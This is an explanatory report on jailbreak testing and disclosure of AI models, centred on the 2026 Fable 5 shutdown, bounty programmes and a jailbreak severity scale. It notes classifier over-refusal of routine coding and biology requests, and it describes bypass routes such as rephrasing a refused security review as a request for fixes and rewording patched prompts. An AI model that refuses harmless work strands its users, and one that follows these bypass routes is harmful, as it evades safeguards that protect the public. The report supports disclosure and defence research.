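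Outside testers also raise false alarms, often because they report their best attempt out of many. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing success rates measured in different ways to judging one drug by its two-year survival rate and its rival by its three-year rate. Developers can filter out false alarms by trying to reproduce each result. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are real, and its check confirms every real one but also 5% of the others. It would confirm 69 reports, 49 of them false. A second, independent check of the same quality would leave about 22, nearly all real. This takes staff time, but far less than finding the 20 failures from scratch.

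The objection that public testers help attackers is stronger. Once Pliny had posted a working prompt for GPT-4o, using it took no skill. The usual reply, that criminals search for jailbreaks anyway and launch-week testers mostly use known methods, is partly right, but an attacker who knows of a method may still lack a version that works today. Testers can also report privately to the developer before publishing, or not publish at all. Longpre and colleagues think confusing reporting channels are one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

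The hardest objection to answer is that a failure may harm people before anyone reports it. The 100 cases in 100 million conversations are real events, and the person who discovers a failure may be its first victim. ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery within days, but by then it had been flattering people who were making real decisions. Learning about failures this way may be acceptable when they are minor or reversible, but not when one could kill thousands of people, however quickly the developer issues a patch.

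### Dangers that must be found before release

Only a test before release can prevent the first case, because the developer can still decide not to launch. Staff, unlike users of a closed model, can also switch off the safeguards in an isolated environment and measure what the model can do, without publishing the answers. If the model can't help with a biological weapon even with its safeguards off, a jailbreak won't enable it to.

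According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' safety policies commonly require them to test for dangerous abilities first, then add safeguards, then assess the remaining risk, often with red-teaming. Some policies also set conditions for stopping release or development. In the versions the report covers, Meta's policy is not to release a model it rates as high risk, and OpenAI's is to halt development at its Critical level until the safeguards and security controls meet a set standard.

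A long list of refused prompts can't meet this need, because the most important failures may be too rare for any list of practical length to catch. Nobody knows how often models fail on weapons requests, but Kaur argues that if the rate is low enough, developers should stop building larger lists and rely on other evidence. Expert searches can supply some of that evidence if the developer has shown that they work on a model known to be dangerous. Developers can also act without proof, as several did in 2025 when they added stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold.

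These policies are mostly voluntary, and outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow them. The policies also focus on a few extreme dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they give less attention to unlawful surveillance and to intimate images made without consent, so a developer could follow its policy and still release a model that helps with either.

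## How a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Developers usually decide for themselves how to respond to a jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government intervened over one, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led a company to suspend general access to a model.

### The order and the shutdown

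Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite safeguards meant to stop it from looking for them. The government learned of their report within days.

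Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to Anthropic, the directive barred all foreign nationals from using both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

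On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The company was still negotiating over which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Public knowledge of the report comes mainly from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who have both read it. Moussouris founded Luta Security, helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Anthropic sent her a research paper on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and asked for her opinion. She doesn't name its source, but Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the paper to Amazon's cloud division. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying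 her.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked for fixes instead, Fable 5 complied. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

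Anthropic describes the outcome a little differently, saying that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may well refer to the same output. A script that tests a repair often tries to trigger the flaw, which would succeed on an unrepaired system, so both defenders and attackers could use it.

Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work. Security staff find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a model can't fix a flaw it can't recognise. She thought removing the ability would make the model worse at defence. Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although she said her colleagues had not read the paper.

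Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models to test whether the bypass gave users any capability they didn't already have. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is the right one to make, and anyone with the report could repeat it.

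The researchers used known or planted flaws, and Anthropic described the ones it had seen as relatively simple. It is still unclear what would happen if somebody asked Fable 5 to fix a program containing a flaw that only a model of its ability could find. The repair might reveal the flaw, and Moussouris's argument that finding and fixing are inseparable makes this more plausible. Testers could check by planting flaws that weaker models miss and seeing whether the classifiers intervene. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes such a test. Anthropic says only that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models.

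### The government's reasons

Officials have explained why the controls ended better than why they began. Anthropic said that the directive cited national security powers but gave no details of the concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress". ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes a later letter, first reported by the BBC, in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Lutnick wrote on social media that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

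CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials acted because they concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too. They were reacting to Amazon's report and to another researcher's claim. Pliny had separately claimed a jailbreak, which Anthropic disputed. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the concern was that Amazon's report made more damaging jailbreaks seem imminent.

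Accounts from unnamed sources are harder to rely on. Axios blamed personality clashes, citing people close to Anthropic and others familiar with the administration's thinking. Willison called the article the best collection of "behind-the-scenes gossip" on the affair so far. One of Axios's sources suggested that a change of attitude might be enough to restore access. Senator Mark Warner also asked whether something other than national security was behind the decision, and pointed to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it declined to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute makes the suspicion understandable, but it isn't evidence of why the Commerce Department acted in June.

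The security argument has some force. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards kept those abilities out of reach in Fable 5. A narrow bypass found in the first three days might have led to a wider one, as AISI thought its own unfinished attack might. An official who couldn't tell how widely Amazon's method would work had reason to want a pause.

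But comparing Fable 5 with other models would have answered much of the question, and Anthropic said on the day of the order that other public models could find the flaws it had reviewed. Banning users by nationality also did little to address the danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the ban would have cut off foreign hospitals but not American criminals. Because it could not, everyone lost access, including people who used Fable 5 to secure their own code.

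Anthropic also argued more broadly that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". AISI had broken every system it had tested by the end of 2025, which supports the premise. Anthropic instead tries to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and to catch the people who use them, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for that purpose. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent law and on technical grounds.

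### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean far fewer failures than the rate in Anthropic's post. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a different one with the same aim.

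The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists considered the original safeguards strong, even though their reported failure had led the department to restrict the model.

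The price of the new classifier was more interruptions to harmless work, particularly routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. To see why a fix for one bypass would affect other users, it helps to know what the classifiers are trying to separate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders.
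- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, are routine for professionals with permission and dangerous in other hands.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, tend to help defenders more.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the top two groups. But the same code may belong to the person asking or to someone they plan to steal from, and the request may not show which. Anthropic therefore uses a safety margin that also blocks a large share of the low-risk group and some benign requests.

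To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that users make a million coding requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 10,000 harmless requests and misses ten harmful ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 50,000 harmless requests and misses two harmful ones. The wide margin therefore stops eight more harmful requests but interrupts 40,000 more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile if one of the eight could shut down a hospital, but not if all eight asked for something in a textbook.

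A wide margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Disguising a request may make it look a little safer than it is, which could be enough to get a code review past the classifier but not a request for ransomware. But people can't see where the margin ends, so any bypass looks like a breach of something important. Fable 5 refused a code review that many developers would expect from any good model. If Anthropic had allowed such reviews from the start, the Amazon researchers would have had much less to report.

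Anthropic placed the Amazon finding inside the margin and also called it "a borderline case". "Borderline" seems fairer, at least for the code that demonstrated a flaw. Anthropic's own categories put exploit development in the high-risk group, and the company says it blocks models from generating exploits automatically. Demonstrating an easy, known flaw may do no harm, but it resembles what the company says it intends to stop.

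When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws from the Amazon report and write the demonstration, so for those tasks the classifier mostly changes which model does the work. Its benefit should come from harder flaws that Fable 5 might find and Opus 4.8 would miss.

Days after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it had got worse, citing tighter limits on coding and refusals of basic biology questions. Only the coding complaints fit what Anthropic had announced, since the new classifier targets a cybersecurity technique. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its writer also ran into the safeguards and was switched to Opus 4.8 while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

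Alongside the technical fix, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards so that officials could test them independently, and provide computing power for the government's own tests. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using against a power grid, it said it would start putting preliminary defences in place as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks for review.

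### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of the Amazon finding. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

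The draft scores a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then adds the scores. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter could make work, but whose output would impress a professional hacker, could therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower.

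If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, since Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, lists two more of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is a CJS-0.

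The table applies the four criteria to the Amazon finding. The ratings are the author's, not Anthropic's, and use words instead of points because the evidence doesn't support anything more precise.

| Criterion | What it measures | Evidence from the Amazon finding | Author's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Less capable models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | Zero |
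| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws, but one kind of task and one reported demonstration | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill it takes to produce a working attack | A simple request, followed by several manual steps | Medium |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A request that programmers make anyway, described in public by June 15 | High |

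The zero for capability gain makes the finding a CJS-0 whatever the other three ratings are, so the result depends entirely on Anthropic's comparison with other models. If the same request also got Fable 5 to reveal flaws that other models miss, the capability gain would be above zero and the high discoverability rating would count.

Assessors can also raise a level when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that would take a long time to patch. Moussouris's view that the ability can't be removed supports doing so here. But Anthropic had a classifier ready in less than three weeks, though it blocks some legitimate work.

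Measuring capability gain against other available tools is a sensible way to judge whether one model adds to the danger, but it works less well for the industry as a whole. If five companies' models could all be tricked into giving the same serious help, each company could point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero, and a dangerous situation would be recorded as five informational findings.

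Resilient Cyber notes that CVSS scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed a particular organisation is, and that many security teams spent years fixing things in the wrong order because they relied on the scores alone. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than the same jailbreak of a model that can operate a company's live systems. The article also argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and that an independent body should run it instead, such as OWASP, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8. Its author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral either, but the objection is sound because Anthropic had a large financial stake in whether the Amazon finding was minor.

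In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) also compares this system to CVSS. The three criteria in the headline (capability gains, scope and ease of deployment) closely match three of Anthropic's, so the proposal may be a later version of the July draft, though this isn't confirmed. As of early December, no developer or government appears to have announced adopting either one.

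### The different treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, eight days after Fable 5 came back. The White House approved the wider release, even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing. Going by the public descriptions, those jailbreaks were much more serious than the Amazon finding that led to Fable 5's shutdown, and they would score higher for breadth on Anthropic's scale. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the Amazon finding as an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

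Timing probably explains some of this. OpenAI had time to work on AISI's jailbreaks before the public launch, which followed a preview that *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes as government-mandated. By the time the government heard about the Amazon report, anyone could use Fable 5. But the US government had also helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, so early access can't be the whole explanation. Officials may have learned from the first case or trusted OpenAI more. It isn't clear whether they knew about AISI's jailbreaks when they approved the release.

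Nothing about the models obviously explains the difference. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that both held up when FAR.AI tested them in July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier to Fable 5. The June order also didn't cover OpenAI's Daybreak, although CyberScoop says Daybreak has similar abilities to find and patch flaws.

A launch-week report can therefore have consequences out of proportion to its findings. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of depending on AI services that could disappear from the global market. Moussouris argued in July that the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the restrictions but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

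*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but chose not to publish it. Researchers who find a jailbreak in a new model still can't look up how serious it must be for the government to take the model offline.

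## How outsiders report what they find, and what gets fixed

Working out whom to tell about a jailbreak can take longer than finding it. Rich Barton-Cooper got a jailbreak template working in an afternoon in September 2025 and later tried it on 23 models. When the results appeared in 2026, Barton-Cooper had still not managed to share the template with every affected developer.

### One jailbreak and several inboxes

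Barton-Cooper found the jailbreak by accident on September 9 while working at MATS, an AI safety research programme. Barton-Cooper had been planning to publish the code it came from. It took about three days to confirm that the jailbreak worked unchanged on three of the four leading models of the time. If Barton-Cooper hadn't checked, the planned release would have put most of a working jailbreak online.

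Barton-Cooper began contacting developers that month. Some had no official route for such reports, so Barton-Cooper also relied on informal contacts. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes model behaviour from its bug bounty and directs reports about it to an email address. In October, Barton-Cooper emailed that address with screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the only response was an automated reply.

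Some developers later fixed the weakness, while others released new models that still had it. The template later mostly failed on Grok 4. xAI may have acted on the report without saying so, or it may have improved its safeguards for some other reason. The company could easily have sent Barton-Cooper a short personal reply to show that somebody had read about the chemical weapon.

Google doesn't accept jailbreaks in its disclosure programme either, because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. It relies instead on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these, a thumbs-down button with a few preset labels and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button is a reasonable way to report a rude answer, but neither tool let them describe a jailbreak method, such as a reusable way to get weapons instructions. Neither came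 with a promise that anyone would act.

Personal contacts help, but only to a limited extent. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Gleave finds that companies listen to its reports but dispute how serious the problems are, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a company records a danger and then fails to fix it, the record could help future plaintiffs prove negligence, so the company may prefer not to acknowledge the report. Legal scholars gave a similar warning in 2024. As evidence that companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak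 report for fear of lawsuits, and outsiders would see much the same silence if the safety team were overworked.

### What companies pay for, and what they keep secret

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for reports of biology jailbreaks, Anthropic through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and OpenAI through the Bio Bounty Program it announced on July 9 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks that month.

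| Programme | What it accepts | Highest reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that produce detailed answers about biological threats | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, which covers even fixed flaws |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set challenge on GPT-5.6 or later models | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No agreement; finders can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |

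Both paid programmes require people to apply. Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to a model with its current classifiers, along with a set of harmful biological questions. It pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, using an unpublished scoring guide. In the previous version of OpenAI's challenge, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a participant needed one prompt that would get answers to five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

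Rewards for jailbreaks have grown. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an earlier programme, and in July OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI still pays much more for ordinary software flaws, and an exceptional one can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). This is possibly because engineers can confirm a software flaw more easily. They can run the reporter's demonstration, find the faulty code and check that the repair worked. A jailbreak may work in one conversation and fail in the next, and no single line of code is at fault.

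Biology is also only one area of risk. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as prompt injection, provided that the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private campaigns on particular types of harm. Before GPT-5.6 Sol launched, AISI repeatedly got it to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI had no bounty designed for a hobbyist who did the same after launch, although it considers some unlisted flaws case by case.

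Anthropic's cyber programme has much looser terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak and also report it to other affected companies. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the June shutdown, since the company kept its biology programme closed. That is plausible, but the difference may also reflect security researchers' long tradition of publishing what they find, which biological weapons researchers don't share.

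Some secrecy is justified because a successful submission to a biology programme contains what the safeguards are meant to block. But Anthropic's agreement goes further, requiring participants to get permission before discussing any jailbreak, even one that the company has fixed. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". The older custom in software security was to let the finder publish after an embargo of a few months.

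These agreements also make it harder to warn other companies. In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each one separately. But a participant in its biology programme who found a jailbreak that also worked on Gemini might need Anthropic's consent before telling Google.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Companies would publish their scoring guides, and an independent expert could review disputed scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would both benefit from better terms for outside testers, but the changes would also help companies learn of jailbreaks that affect their own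 models.

### Work done on the companies' terms

A broader objection is that outsiders who look for flaws end up improving a commercial product for little or no pay. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) encourages literary scholars to study language models but warns that companies may absorb their criticism by patching the weaknesses they find and marketing the results as new strengths.

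Some bounty terms support this complaint. Anthropic can indefinitely use whatever participants submit without owing them anything more. In the GPT-5.5 programme, OpenAI promised the full $25,000 only to the first person to clear all five questions, and it could choose whether to give smaller awards for partial successes. If ten experts each spent 100 hours on the challenge and one succeeded, the reward would average $25 an hour across the group. The other nine might earn nothing, and none of the ten could publish what they had learned. OpenAI could still cite the failed attempts as evidence that its safeguards had held.

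Many hobbyists test models for fun, though, and fixing a flaw can protect the public as well as the company's sales. Testers can also earn money elsewhere. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The objection is stronger when a company pays nothing for a finding and also controls what the finder can say about it. Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing but lets people publish their findings and get credit for them.

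Poor terms may also drive some testers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions on the forum Hacker News to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one from a user with relevant interests who thought the secrecy agreement was too demanding. A few comments can't establish how many capable people stayed away, but they suggest that a bounty could get few successful entries because it attracted too few good testers, which would make the model look safer than it is.

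### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testers outside the official programmes also take a legal risk. To find out whether a model will help with a forbidden request, they usually have to make the request, which breaks the developer's usage policy. The developer could close their accounts or take legal action. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish testers for research done in good faith.

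In the May 2026 version of its security bounty policy, Anthropic promised not to take legal action against people who follow the policy's rules, though it reserves the right to decide whether they acted in good faith. It also promised to acknowledge reports within three working days. But the policy covers flaws in infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead, so a jailbreaker can't be sure that the promise of legal protection applies. That promise also doesn't cover account closures, which could be enough to end a research project.

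People in the paid biology programmes have clearer permission because the company has invited them to attack its model. That protection comes with the secrecy agreement, and anyone the company rejects doesn't get it.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Others argued that coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing, should cover safety problems such as bias as well as security flaws.

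Some of them tested these ideas in 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The exercise was smaller than the one in 2023, when more than 2,000 people tried to make models from eight companies misbehave, but it was closer to a real reporting process. Representatives of OLMo's safety programme reviewed the reports and paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. Both sides could judge a report against that documentation. Anthropic and Pliny had nothing similar to refer to when they argued about whether Fable 5 had been jailbroken.

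In 2025 Longpre and colleagues added proposals for standard flaw reports and a shared system for distributing them. Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 and 2025 proposals. Anthropic, for example, makes a legal promise covering security research and allows publication under its cyber programme. But none of the terms described here gives independent jailbreakers both kinds of protection proposed in 2024.

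### One report for several companies

A jailbreak that works on several models takes more work to report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that each had different questions and different rules about anonymity and publication.

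The FLARE-AI system accepts reports of any flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case. The system suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report. When the first version came out on July 1, 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, users could download the completed report and a list of recipients.

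FLARE-AI would have saved Barton-Cooper some form-filling, but it couldn't have made xAI reply. It is also a reporting system and doesn't pay bounties. In 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, launched 0DIN, which offered to pay for flaws in several companies' models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to check who is submitting a jailbreak, grade it by a common standard and tell every affected developer and relevant government body at once. After an embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay a reward funded by the developers. They base the idea on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Because developers would fund the new organisation, it would need rules to stop them from influencing the grades. It would also hold working jailbreaks that many criminals would like to steal.

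### Whether to publish a working method

Publishing a jailbreak in full warns every developer and customer at once, lets others check it, and makes it hard for the company to ignore. OpenAI patched Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak after the prompt appeared on X, while Barton-Cooper's private report to xAI got an automated reply. A frustrated researcher could easily conclude that publicity works better, but two cases involving different companies don't prove it.

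When outsiders post their findings publicly, attackers can read them too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A working prompt would save such a group time.

Keeping a method private works only until somebody else finds it. Pliny independently developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.2 using techniques similar to Barton-Cooper's, and posted it slightly later. Barton-Cooper therefore kept one template from attackers, but not the general idea behind it.

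Companies can also encourage publication without meaning to. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a public technique the highest score for discoverability and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential a zero. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but if companies use the total score to decide what to fix first, a researcher who stays quiet may wait longer for a fix than one who posts the method online. A developer could avoid this by basing its deadline for a fix on the score the jailbreak would have if it leaked.

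In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak method but, unlike with the GPT-4o prompt, did not release it. If the method worked, withholding it kept it from people who would misuse it. But outsiders could not test the method themselves, so the claim is weaker evidence than the GPT-4o prompt was. A private demonstration to AISI or another independent tester could establish whether such a method works without making it public.

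As a compromise, Barton-Cooper published success rates for named models and the broad types of technique involved, which were already public, but withheld the template. Customers can see which models were vulnerable, although other researchers can't fully check the results. Developers and government institutes can request a private report. Even the published detail carries some risk, because attackers can use it to choose which models to try.

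The software industry's usual compromise, publishing a flaw after it is fixed, works less well for jailbreaks. An update can often remove a software flaw completely, so publishing the flaw afterwards mainly endangers people who haven't installed the update. A jailbreak fix may stop only the reported version, and the same method may still work on another company's model. It is therefore safest to publish the general lesson and keep the working prompt private unless there is good evidence that the fix will last.

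### How long fixes last

A developer can respond to a jailbreak by blocking the reported wording, training a classifier on examples of the method, or retraining the model. Blocking the wording is quick but easy to get around. Pliny has described getting supposedly patched prompts to work again by changing a couple of words. Even a more thorough fix may miss variants of the original attack. AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had tried to fix.

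A high blocking rate may not be enough if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past a classifier, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts aren't independent, and a hundred blocked requests should alert the company's monitoring staff. Still, the calculation shows why a classifier works better when the company also bans people who keep attacking it.

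Retesting later models gives some evidence of lasting improvement. With reasoning off, Barton-Cooper's template worked on 96% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro but 34% of those to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is unclear whether a report caused the drop, because developers were also improving their safeguards in general.

A fix can also become less effective when the company releases a new model, because a new pretraining run can change which jailbreaks work best. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping every reported jailbreak and trying it, with variations, on each new release. OpenAI ran old jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to share such data with one another, and they want their proposed organisation to publish how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak. Outsiders can currently only guess this from scattered retests.

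Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, retesting can't protect anyone from those copies, because the developer can't recall them. An embargo on publishing a jailbreak also helps much less than usual, since the copies will be just as vulnerable when it ends. A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak should still tell the developer, who can use it to test the next version. But there may never be a safe date to publish the prompt.
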